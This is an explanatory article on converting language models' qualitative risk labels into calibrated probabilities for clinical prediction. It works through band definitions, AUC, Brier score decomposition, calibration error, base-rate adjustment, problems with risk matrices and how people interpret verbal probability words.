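# Converting the risk labels of language models (Low, Moderate, High) into calibrated probabilities

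## Risk labels, score bands and calibration

Large language models (LLMs) can read a patient's record and estimate the risk of an event such as a stroke or a return to hospital. They often give the estimate as a risk label, such as Low, Moderate or High. Researchers and software usually need a number instead, to average risks, compare them or apply a treatment rule. To get one, people assign each label a range of probabilities (a band) or a single figure that stands for the band (a representative value), often its midpoint. The number is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event.

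Suppose a hospital uses a language model to estimate the risk that a patient going home today will be readmitted within 30 days. The model outputs "Moderate". The hospital's software uses a table to convert Moderate to 50%, the middle of the scale, and stores that number in the patient's record. Clinic nurses must phone every patient whose readmission risk is 40% or more, so a nurse phones this patient.

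A programmer, not the model, supplied the 50% when filling in the table, perhaps months before this patient arrived. If Moderate meant "about average for a hospital patient", the right figure was probably nearer 20%, and the rule would not have triggered a call. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, found that 20.5% of the discharges in their test data, which came from the MIMIC-IV research database of US hospital records, were followed by readmission within 30 days.

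*Resource RiskAssessment*, from Health Level Seven International (HL7), describes how to record a risk in FHIR, the usual standard for exchanging health records. It has one optional field for a probability and another for a qualitative risk such as low, medium or high, so a record can hold "Moderate" without anyone having to invent a probability. The fields for the outcome and the time frame are also optional, which is less helpful because nobody can check a moderate risk without knowing the event and the period it covers.

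HL7 also defines the words, though without percentages. In its *Risk Probability*, a moderate outcome "has a reasonable likelihood of occurrence" and a high one is more likely to occur than not. These definitions matter for the hospital's table because they imply that High starts just above 50%, which makes 50% the top of Moderate rather than its centre.

### Three routes from label to number

In the readmission example, the model gave only a label and a person supplied the band. Vague language is commonly converted to numbers this way. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how hand-written rules might turn "I am not very sure" into a score of 0.3, or how researchers can learn the mapping from a small set of cases with known answers. A study of brain haemorrhage patients, discussed later, used fixed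 midpoints. When the model gives only a label, the available check is to compare the assigned number with the event rate among patients labelled "Moderate". A mismatch shows that the number is wrong, but not whether the model would have given a better one if asked.

A model can also give a number, which software then assigns to a risk band. The model may state the number as a probability in its answer, or software may compute it from token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word or word piece. Lee and colleagues' model, MedJev, uses token probabilities by comparing those of the letters that mark the answer options. With either kind of number, researchers can test the original values against outcomes before assigning them to bands, and can redraw the bands later if the values were saved.

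Grouping risk scores into classes loses information even when the scores are accurate. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) points out that a class treats everyone in it as having the same risk, while two patients with nearly the same risk may get different treatment if they fall on either side of a cut-off. *The use and drawbacks of risk-grouping in prediction models* gives the example of an "intermediate risk" cancer group whose five-year risk of recurrence may run from 10% to 25%. A patient who would accept further treatment at a 20% risk can't tell from that label whether her own risk is that high.

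Finally, the model may give both a label and a number, as in "Moderate, 8%". One check is whether the number lies inside the label's band, which depends on the scale. 8% fits the Moderate band in the American heart guideline described below, but not in a scale cut into equal thirds. The other check is whether the label and the number each match the outcomes. Agreement between the two is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model could write "High, 80%" for a group of patients of whom 5% have the event. FHIR's listed rules cap the probability at 100 but do not require it to agree with the qualitative field.

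### Where a band gets its authority

Some risk labels are defined by probability bands. The 2026 cholesterol guideline of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association sorts adults by their ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, lists its categories as low (below 3%), borderline (3% to just under 5%), intermediate (5% to just under 10%) and high (10% or more). The European Atherosclerosis Society's *SCORE2 & SCORE2-OP* uses different bands, with moderate from 2% to just under 10%, high from 10% to 20%, and very high above 20%.

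A definition of this kind can't be false, but it applies only to a particular equation and outcome. The European thresholds roughly doubled when the underlying score began to count non-fatal events as well as deaths. The American ones fell because the new equations give estimates about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026). In both cases the thresholds changed although patients' underlying risk had not. A language model's "High" corresponds to the guideline's 10% only if the model applied the guideline, which has to be tested.

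Other bands are set by convention, usually as equal thirds. "Equal thirds" can mean thirds of the probability scale (0 to 33%, 33 to 67%, 67 to 100%) or thirds of the patients, ranked by risk. *Reporting performance of prognostic models in cancer* reports no consensus on how to create risk groups or how many to use. It calls splitting patients into thirds or quarters equally arbitrary, though more efficient than equal intervals, which can leave very few people in the extreme groups.

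The midpoint of a label's score band can be far from the event rate among patients given that label. In Lee and colleagues' data, 2.6% of patients died in hospital. Even if the riskiest third were labelled "High" and included every death, the event rate under that label would be only 7.8%, whereas the midpoint of the top third of the probability scale is 83%.

The remaining way to assign a probability to a label is to measure how often the event occurs in cases given that label. The HEART score, for example, sorts emergency patients with chest pain into low, moderate and high risk of a major cardiac event, using points for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin (a blood marker of heart damage). In the original study, 20.3% of the moderate group had such an event. *Characteristics and Outcomes of Patients With a Moderate History, ECG, Age, Risk Factors, and Troponin (HEART) Score* reports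 that a later multicentre study by the same researchers found a rate of 11.6%. *Validation of the HEART score in Indian population* found a rate of 43% (12 of 28 patients) at a community hospital in Chennai. With only 28 patients, the true rate there could plausibly be from about 27% to 61%, but even the bottom of that range is above both earlier figures.

| Source of the band | Low | Moderate or intermediate | High | Authority |
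|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Eaton, ten-year risk | below 3% | 5% to under 10% | 10% or more | definition |
| EAS, ten-year risk | below 2% | 2% to under 10% | 10% to under 20% | definition |
| Equal thirds of the scale | 0 to 33% | 33 to 67% | 67 to 100% | convention |
| HEART, original study | 2.5% | 20.3% | 72.7% | measurement |
| HEART, later multicentre study | 0.99% | 11.6% | 65.2% | measurement |
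| HEART, Chennai | 2% | 43% | 93% | measurement |

A measured rate is valid for the population that produced it and has to be measured again for any other. Still, of these sources, only a measured rate could show whether the hospital's 50% is accurate as a forecast.

### Ranking patients and getting the numbers right

Risk labels can be judged on discrimination, which is how well they rank patients who have the event above those who don't, and on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities assigned to them match the observed event rates. If ten patients are each given a 20% risk and two of them have the event, those ten forecasts are calibrated. If six have it, the forecasts were far too low, however well the model ranked these ten against the other patients.

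The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). It is the chance that a random patient with the event ranks above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. Because it depends only on ranking, it can be calculated from labels without probabilities. Suppose a model labels five patients. The two who will have the event get High and Moderate, and the three who won't have it get Moderate, Low and Low. That makes six pairs of one patient with the event and one without. The High patient ranks higher in all three of her pairs, and the Moderate patient with the event ranks higher in two and ties in one. The AUC is 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92.

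Now let someone assign 10% to Low, 50% to Moderate and 90% to High. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The High patient contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, the two Moderate patients 0.25 each and the two Low patients 0.01 each. The sum is 0.53, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.106, where lower is better.

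Expected calibration error (ECE) first groups the forecasts, takes the gap between the average forecast and the event rate in each group, and then averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (group size / N) × |event rate − average forecast|

With three labels, the labels are the natural groups for computing the expected calibration error (ECE). Low has two patients, a forecast of 10% and no events, so its gap is 0.10. Moderate has two patients, a forecast of 50% and one event, so its gap is zero. High has one patient, a forecast of 90% and one event, so its gap is 0.10. Weighting each gap by the label's share of the five patients gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

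If the programmer had instead typed 1%, 5% and 9%, every patient would keep the same place in the ranking, so the AUC would stay at 0.92, but the other two measures would get much worse. The software could also ignore the labels and give all five patients 40%, the share of the group that has the event (the base rate). Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant prediction equal to the base rate has an ECE of zero but does not distinguish any case from another.

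| Numbers for Low, Moderate, High | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50%, 90% | 0.92 | 0.106 | 0.06 |
| 1%, 5%, 9% | 0.92 | 0.347 | 0.37 |
| 40% for everyone | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0 |

On the Brier score, the well-ranked patients with the bad numbers come out worse than the patients with no ranking at all.

The AUC depends only on the order of a model's probabilities, so the ranking can be perfect even when the probabilities are badly wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for ovarian tumours with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% at which surgeons often choose the more extensive operation. That 10% is a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than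 not acting.

MedJev's unaltered forecasts also ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated. For death in hospital, its AUC was 0.926, at least as good as that of a conventional model that Lee and colleagues had trained on local records. But its average forecast was 31.2% in a population where 2.6% died, and its ECE was 0.286. Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller language model in the same comparison, had an AUC of only 0.711 but an ECE of 0.02. That ECE is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast of zero for every patient would have an ECE of 0.026.

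Miscalibration changes who gets treated. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British equations for ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a validation study in 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing by AUC alone would therefore favour NICE Framingham, which selects nearly twice as many men for treatment.

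### The risk of an event and confidence in an answer

A forecast of a 30% chance of stroke is calibrated if, among many patients given that forecast, about 30 in 100 have a stroke, whereas 30% confidence in a diagnosis is calibrated if about 30 in 100 of the many diagnoses given that confidence are correct. Much of the research on language models and calibration concerns confidence in answers. Wang and Zhang, for example, define a confidence score as the degree to which a specific answer is believed to be correct.

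Models and people use Low, Moderate and High to express both risk and confidence, and confusing the two can reverse a forecast. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient will have a stroke this year, and the model answers "No" with High confidence. That answer implies a low risk of stroke, but software that copies "High" into a risk field records a high one. For a yes-or-no question, confidence is easy to convert to risk, because 90% confidence in "no" means a 10% risk. This conversion doesn't work with several possible diagnoses. If a model is 30% sure of migraine, the remaining 70% covers every other diagnosis, and stroke's share cannot be determined from that answer.

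Good calibration on exam answers does not ensure good calibration on patient outcomes. MedJev's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of medical exam questions and diagnostic cases, but between 0.08 and 0.29 on five yes-or-no outcomes for real patients. A vendor's proof that a model is well calibrated on exam answers is therefore little evidence that its forecasts of death or readmission are well calibrated.

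People also use "confidence" to mean how precisely the evidence establishes the risk itself. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models can distinguish this from the likelihood of the event. They simulated a prediction system that returns 100 sample probabilities for each case, and varied both the most likely value and the spread. With a most likely value of 25%, the samples might range from roughly 14% to 38%, or only from 22% to 28%, which is a much more precise estimate of the same likelihood.

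Nine models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty. They usually made the same choice when given the same input, but their choices often failed to follow the underlying quantities, and they did substantially worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. Giving them the summary figures directly, so that they had nothing to estimate, did not fix this. The calibration score in this experiment checks whether stronger words go with larger values, which is closer to a test of ranking than to a comparison with event rates, and is easier to pass.

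## What converting a label to a number does to the forecast

A model can rank patients well and still produce a poor forecast once someone attaches a number to each label. The Brier score splits into one part due to the labels and another due to the table that converts them to numbers.

### The cost of a wrong number

Take all the patients who get the same label. Let r be their event rate and s the number that the software assigns to the label. Each patient with the event adds (1 − s)² to the total, and each patient without it adds s². Since a share r of the group has the event, the group's mean Brier score is

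r(1 − s)² + (1 − r)s² = r(1 − r) + (r − s)²

If a label is converted to the number s and the event happens at rate r under that label, the average Brier score for the label is r(1 − r) + (s − r)². The first term depends only on r, so no choice of number can reduce it. The second term is the part of the score that a wrong conversion adds, and it is zero when s equals r. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that the same algebra holds for one patient with a known true risk.

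Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the group's score, while an error of 35 points adds 0.1225. The formula also ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low, which can lead to odd rankings. In an example that Hoessly discusses, the true risk is 10%, and a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1, while a forecast of 25% has 0.1125. By this measure, it's better to convert "Low" to 0% than to 25%, although a doctor worried about missing the event might well disagree.

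Suppose a model labels 1,000 patients, 100 of whom later have the event. The software divides the probability scale into thirds at whole percentages (0 to 33%, 33 to 67% and 67 to 100%). The midpoints are 16.5%, 50% and 83.5%, which the software rounds to 17%, 50% and 84%.

| Label | Patients | Events | Event rate (r) | Midpoint (s) | r(1 − r) | (r − s)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 21 | 3% | 17% | 0.0291 | 0.0196 |
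| Moderate | 200 | 30 | 15% | 50% | 0.1275 | 0.1225 |
| High | 100 | 49 | 49% | 84% | 0.2499 | 0.1225 |

Weighting each row by its share of patients gives 0.071 for the unavoidable part and 0.050 for the avoidable part, so the Brier score is 0.121. The average forecast is 30.3%, about three times the base rate of 10%. The expected calibration error is 0.203. It equals the gap between the average forecast and the base rate here because all three midpoints are too high.

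If the software ignored the labels and gave every patient 10%, it would score 0.090. If it converted the labels to their event rates, 3%, 15% and 49%, it would score 0.071. The midpoints and the event rates rank the patients in the same order, so the AUC is 0.81 for both.

| Conversion | AUC | Mean forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints: 17%, 50%, 84% | 0.81 | 30.3% | 0.121 |
| 10% for everyone | 0.50 | 10% | 0.090 |
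| Event rates: 3%, 15%, 49% | 0.81 | 10% | 0.071 |

Used properly, these labels improve the score by 0.019 over the base rate, and about four-fifths of that improvement comes from the 100 patients in the High group. But the midpoints worsen the score by 0.050, more than two and a half times as much. A hospital that looked only at the 0.121 might conclude that the labels carry no information about its patients, when the poor score is mostly due to the three midpoints, which are easy to change.

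Weather forecasters have names for these quantities. In the usual decomposition, set out by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast (0.090 here), resolution is the improvement that the labels make possible (0.019), and reliability is the amount that the wrong numbers add to the score (0.050). "Reliability" is a confusing name because a large value is bad. A set of converted labels beats the base rate only if its reliability term is smaller than its resolution term.

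Even without a table of labels, we know that a Brier score can't be lower than the squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate, because the mean of the squared errors is never smaller than the square of the mean error. MedJev, the language model from the previous section, gave an average forecast of 31.2% for death in hospital, when 2.6% of patients died. Its unaltered forecasts must therefore have scored at least 0.286², or 0.082. Forecasting 2.6% for every patient would have scored 0.025, so the unaltered forecasts scored at least three times worse.

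### What a band throws away

Even with the right number attached, a label treats different patients alike. Suppose each patient in a band has a true risk p, and software knows it. A patient forecast at p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). If m is the average of these risks, the average score in the band is m minus the mean of p². If the software gives everyone m instead, the average score is m − m². The difference between the two is

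mean of p² − m² = the variance of p within the band

So replacing calibrated individual probabilities with the band's mean costs exactly the variance inside the band.

To estimate this loss for the 1,000 patients, suppose half the High group had a true risk of 30% and half 68%, which still averages 49%. Let Moderate be an even mix of 8% and 22%, and Low an even mix of 1% and 5%. The variances within the High, Moderate and Low groups are 0.0361, 0.0049 and 0.0004, and weighting them by group size gives a loss of 0.0049. Perfect individual forecasts would score 0.066 instead of 0.071. Using the midpoints worsened the score by about ten times as much. The splits are invented, and a wider spread would increase the loss, but the example suggests correcting the numbers before addressing the width of the bands.

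The Brier score also understates how much the mix can matter for a particular patient. If the 30% half were women and the 68% half were men, a forecast of 49% would be right for the group as a whole but off by 19 percentage points for every person in it. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, warn that a model that is well calibrated across a whole population can still be miscalibrated within subpopulations, and that this can worsen unequal care.

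Real forecasts aren't perfectly calibrated, so the loss from grouping them needs two further terms. Stephenson and colleagues show that when forecasts vary within a band, the full decomposition is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-band variance − within-band covariance

The covariance term measures whether patients with higher forecasts inside a band have the event more often. The formula subtracts this term twice and adds the variance once. For individually calibrated forecasts, the covariance equals the variance, so the net gain is one variance, which matches the calculation above. Both terms are zero for a user who receives only the band's average forecast.

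Their test case was whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. Across 4,928 forecasts the Brier score was 0.19, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. Grouping the forecasts into a few equal bands raised the score by up to 25%, and the within-band terms remained substantial with five bands or fewer. Three labels are well inside that range. But the ocean was warmer than normal about half the time, so useful forecasts could spread across the whole scale. For a rare event most risks lie close together near zero, and there is less variance to lose. (A later section covers the losses that researchers measured by rounding forecasters' numbers.)

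Grouping can also improve the score when the differences between forecasts within a band are noise. The covariance is then zero, and averaging removes the variance, which only worsens the score. The two terms cancel when the event rate rises by half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of forecast. If a model writes 62% for some patients and 71% for others in the same band, keeping the two numbers improves the score only if the event rate is more than 4.5 percentage points higher among the 71% patients. This matters for language models because they can write a figure like 71% even when nothing supports the second digit.

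### A good Brier score with a bad forecast

The unavoidable term r(1 − r) is small when an event is rare, which makes Brier scores easy to misread. A clear example is *An In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Model for Acute Pesticide Poisoning* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used logistic regression, not a language model, to predict which patients at a Korean hospital would die within 14 days. The researchers tested the model on 317 patients and divided them into thirds by predicted risk.

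| Risk group | Patients | Mean prediction | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 105 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium | 107 | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| High | 105 | 70.3% | 43.8% |

The predictions imply about 89 deaths, but 51 patients died. Jeon and colleagues note that the model overestimated risk in every group, yet in the next paragraph they cite a Brier score of 0.1051 as evidence of "excellent calibration".

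With 51 deaths among 317 patients, a constant forecast of 16.1% would have a Brier score of 0.135 without ranking any patient above another. The converted labels' score of 0.105 is an improvement, but on a baseline that was already low. The gaps between predicted and observed rates in the three groups account for about 0.025 of the 0.105, nearly all of it in the High group. The expected calibration error over those groups is 0.12.

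The study also shows that coarse labels, converted to accurate rates, can forecast better than precise but inaccurate probabilities. Giving every patient the observed death rate of their group (0%, 4.7% or 43.8%) would score 0.097, better than the model's individual predictions, even though the model ranked patients very well (its AUC was 0.923). This comparison favors the labels, since the rates come from the same patients.

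Hoessly lists five common misconceptions about the Brier score, including the belief that a low score indicates good calibration. In his simulations, one set of forecasts is always 10 points too high and another is randomly 10 points too high or too low. Both have a median Brier score of 0.176, although only the first set is badly off on average. Scores for different events are even less comparable. In the same simulations, a model of osteoporosis with a constant 10-point error scored 0.064, while perfect forecasts of who smokes scored 0.168. The smoking forecasts scored worse because about 26% of people in the underlying data smoked, while only 7% had osteoporosis. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a vendor's Brier score of 0.06 unless it also knows the score of a forecast that always gives the base rate.

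### The same labels in another population

The event rates of 3%, 15% and 49% are right for the 1,000 patients used to calculate them. Suppose the hospital gives the same model to a clinic where only 2% of patients have the event. To predict the event rate among patients labeled "High" there, the hospital needs the label's likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with the event who get that label divided by the share of patients without the event who get it.

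Of the 100 patients who had the event, the model labeled 49 High. Of the 900 who did not, it labeled 51 High, or 5.7%. The likelihood ratio for High is 49% divided by 5.7%, about 8.65. For Moderate it is 30% divided by 18.9%, about 1.59, and for Low it is 21% divided by 75.4%, about 0.28. A Moderate label is therefore only weak evidence that a patient will have the event, raising a 10% risk to 15%.

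Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities, using odds (the chance of the event divided by the chance of no event):

odds given the label = odds in the population × likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 2%, the starting odds are 2/98, or 0.020. Multiplying them by 8.65 gives 0.176, a probability of 15%. At a base rate of 30%, the starting odds are 30/70, and the same calculation gives 79%. "High" at the clinic carries the same risk as "Moderate" did in the original population.

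| Base rate | Event rates for Low, Moderate, High | Brier: those event rates | Brier: 3%, 15%, 49% | Brier: midpoints | Brier: base rate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6%, 3.1%, 15.0% | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 3.0%, 15.0%, 49.0% | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 10.7%, 40.5%, 78.8% | 0.141 | 0.176 | 0.146 | 0.210 |

When the event rate is 2%, the numbers that were perfectly calibrated in the first population score worse than a forecast that ignores the labels. At 30%, the midpoints, which scored so badly before, come close to the best possible score. For this model, using the midpoints amounts to assuming that the event is common, so someone who tested them only on a high-risk ward could conclude that they were sound.

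Adjusting for a different base rate assumes that the model gives each label at the same rates in the two populations, both among patients who have the event and among patients who don't. This assumption can fail if patients without the event are sicker in one hospital and so look more like patients with it. It can also fail if the model responds to the setting. For example, if the prompt mentions a low-risk clinic and the model therefore labels fewer patients High, adjusting for the lower base rate counts the clinic's low risk twice.

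A thyroid cancer study can be used to test this assumption, again with a conventional model. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, predicted which patients' cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. They fixed their risk groups in advance and applied them at two Chinese hospitals with nearly equal base rates, 15.6% and 14.8%. If the assumption held, "High" should have meant nearly the same probability at both.

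Patients labelled High were about half as likely to have the event at the second hospital as at the first. In the first hospital's test set, 12 of the 16 High patients had it (75%), compared with 16 of 43 at the second (37%). The model caught most of the events at both hospitals (12 of 14 and 16 of 18), but at the second it also labelled 27 of the 104 patients without the event High (26%), compared with 4 of 76 at the first (5%). The likelihood ratio for a High label therefore fell from about 16 to about 3.4. These are small groups, but the rise from 5% to 26% is too large to put down to chance. The patients differed in at least one feature that the model relied on. At the second hospital 24% had a TERT promoter mutation, compared with 2% in the first hospital's test set.

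The AUC only fell from 0.896 to 0.892, so a check on ranking alone would have missed the problem. This single study of one disease shows that matching base rates is not enough, but not how often likelihood ratios shift. The event rate in the HEART score's moderate group varied widely between studies. Differences in base rates or in likelihood ratios may explain this, but we can't tell which from the event rates alone. Adjusting by likelihood ratio gives a reasonable first guess for a new population, which can be checked by counting events under each label there.

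### Gaps, overlaps and borrowed cut-points

Gaps between the bands can leave a forecast without a matching label. If Low covers 0 to 25% and Moderate covers 26 to 50%, a forecast of 25.4% belongs to neither. Depending on how it was written, the code may round the forecast down, leave the field empty, or default to the last category in the list, which could be High.

Published bands have such gaps too. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) adapted frequency bands from Britain's National Health Service in which one band ends at 0.099 and the next covers frequencies greater than 0.1. The lowest band starts at 0.000001, but one of the infections they classified, a virus called HTLV, had a lower frequency of 0.0000008. They sensibly called it "extremely low" anyway, but a computer following the written definition could not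 have classified it.

When the ranges of two labels overlap, the same risk can be converted to two different numbers. If Moderate covers 20 to 50% and High covers 40 to 80%, a patient at 45% fits both. Software that uses midpoints will record 35% if the model writes "Moderate" and 60% if it writes "High", a 25-point difference between two correct answers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the bands of the UK National Risk Register, which overlap only at their ends (0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%), so a risk of exactly 5% fits two bands.

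An easy remedy is to assign each boundary to the upper band, so that every probability has exactly one label. For rainfall warnings, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) defines "possible" as at least 10% and less than 40%, and "likely" as at least 40% and less than 70%.

Dividing the scale into equal thirds leaves no gaps, but it can put groups with very different risks in the same band. In the 1,000-patient example, the Low and Moderate groups, at 3% and 15%, both fall in the bottom third. Applied strictly, the bands would merge these 900 patients into Low, label the remaining 100, at 49%, Moderate, and leave High empty. The UK register's bands suit rare events better because each covers a range about five times higher than the one below, but their midpoints can mislead. The midpoint of the 5 to 25% band is 15%, but the average risk is lower if most risks in that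 band lie near the bottom. The top band covers everything over 25%, and its midpoint of 62.5% isn't a reliable estimate of the average unless risks are spread evenly up to 100%.

Many medical studies take their cut-points from their own sample, labeling the top third of patients by predicted risk "high risk". In the pesticide study, High began at 26.4%. In *Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients*, a study of pelvic fractures, it began at 22.1%. In the thyroid study, it began at about 0.3% because the model had given most of its training patients a risk close to zero. A thyroid patient with a predicted risk of 1% was therefore rated High, while a patient in the pesticide study at 20% was rated Medium. Papers like these provide no common probability for "high" to readers or to language models trained on them.

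Splitting a sample into thirds avoids one source of bias. *Reporting performance of prognostic models in cancer* advises against choosing cut-points by looking at which patients had the event, because this is likely to make a model seem considerably better than it is. But cut-points set by thirds still depend on the sample. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* makes a similar complaint about cut-points chosen from outcomes, saying they may be little more than a laborious description of "the middle of the population being studied". Wynants and colleagues add that another sample could yield a different optimal threshold. A hospital that copies a cut-point into its software is therefore using a threshold that depends on the original sample's mix of patients.

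### What the critique of risk matrices adds

Risk managers have argued for years over similar problems with their standard tool, the risk matrix, a table of likelihood against severity whose cells contain ratings such as low, medium and high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give identical ratings to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

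A small example supports the last claim. Suppose frequency and severity are measured from 0 to 1, risk is their product, and each counts as high from 0.5 upwards. A hazard is rated Low if both are low and Medium if only one is high. If frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, every Medium hazard is a smaller risk than every Low one. For example, a hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is Medium, with a risk of 0.065, while a hazard with both at 0.375 is Low, with a risk of 0.141.

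Range compression also occurs with risk labels, since it is another description of the variance inside a band. For the probability of a single event, the reversal can't occur if the bands are in order and each forecast goes into the right one, so a patient at 30% can't end up below a patient at 20%. It can occur when a label mixes probability with severity. A language model asked for a patient's "overall risk" might write High for a small chance of death and Low for a strong chance of a rash. Both labels could be reasonable, but neither can be converted to a probability.

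Vatanpour and colleagues tested the critique on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry, among which the more severe tended to be rarer (the correlation was −0.81). They found range compression, with risks in the "low" category varying a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3 on their scale. But the matrix ranked its categories correctly for the real infections, and a reversal appeared only after they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the originals. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, and that abandoning matrices altogether would go too far. Twelve infections are weak evidence that matrices rank risks correctly, particularly because successful safety measures had left the more dangerous parts of this matrix empty.

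*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them for keeping a workshop on track and directing attention to the largest risks. This argument supports using labels to aid discussion, but not as inputs to a calculation.

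In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland and colleagues found that a risk matrix was not always better than a short text. Comprehension improved when the labels on the axes grew in step with the quantities, as in 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Plain ordinal labels, including Low, Moderate and High, tend to hide how far apart the categories are. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* (2025), healthcare professionals assessed identical scenarios with two kinds of matrix, and their probability estimates differed systematically between the two.

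Taggart and Wilke respond to the critique by repairing the matrix. One of their examples applies to any system that splits an outcome into grades. Suppose a weather service issues a warning only when at least one grade of rain has a 10% chance or higher. One forecast gives 9% each to moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives 11% to moderate rain and 0% to the other two. Only the second triggers a warning, although the first implies a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. Taggart and Wilke solve this by asking for the chance of "moderate or worse", then "severe or worse", and so on. A hospital that asks a model separately about minor, major and fatal bleeding could make the same mistake if the model answers "Low" to all three but the combined risk is high enough to act on.

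One proposed scoring method gives forecasters their best expected score when they choose the category that matches their actual probability. The method works only if every category is defined. Without definitions, two forecasters with identical probabilities can issue different warnings, and nobody can establish afterwards which was right.

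## Experiments on how models translate between risk words and numbers

Defining each category helps only if the people who write and read the labels follow the definitions, and often they don't. Language models learned their vocabulary from what people wrote, so researchers have tested them by giving them a risk word and asking for a number, or the reverse. Most of these experiments use verbal probability expressions such as "rare", "unlikely" or "very likely" instead of Low, Moderate and High. They compare the models' answers with people's answers or with an official scale.

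### What people mean by risk words

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind, while the State Department official who asked about the phrase had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the board members who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

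Kent and a colleague responded with a table that started from numbers and attached phrases to them: 93% for "almost certain" (give or take about 6 points), 75% for "probable" (about 12), 50% for "chances about even" (about 10), 30% for "probably not" (about 10) and 7% for "almost certainly not" (about 5). The table has the kind of gap described in the previous section, since a 15% chance falls between the two lowest phrases. It is also slightly inconsistent with Kent's note to readers. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for the 30% phrase, but the note puts it at about one chance in four. Some colleagues resisted the table as false precision, and its use never became compulsory.

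Kent proposed numbers for writers to use. Researchers study what readers understand by asking people for a percentage and averaging the replies. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected such averages from 20 studies covering 52 expressions. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between groups, which included students, physicians and science writers. The main exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. Mosteller and Youtz also offer a rule that "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 72%, which is 28 points short of certainty, "very likely" should mean about 86%.

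Groups can agree on average even when the individuals within them disagree widely. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand health risks. "Rare" averaged 10%, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 80%. "Common" averaged 58.7%, with answers from 10% to 100%. So if a doctor calls one side effect rare and another common, some patients will think the rare one is more likely. In this review, the halving rule works well for "very likely" (84.3%) but not for "very common", which averaged 60.1%, barely more than "common" alone.

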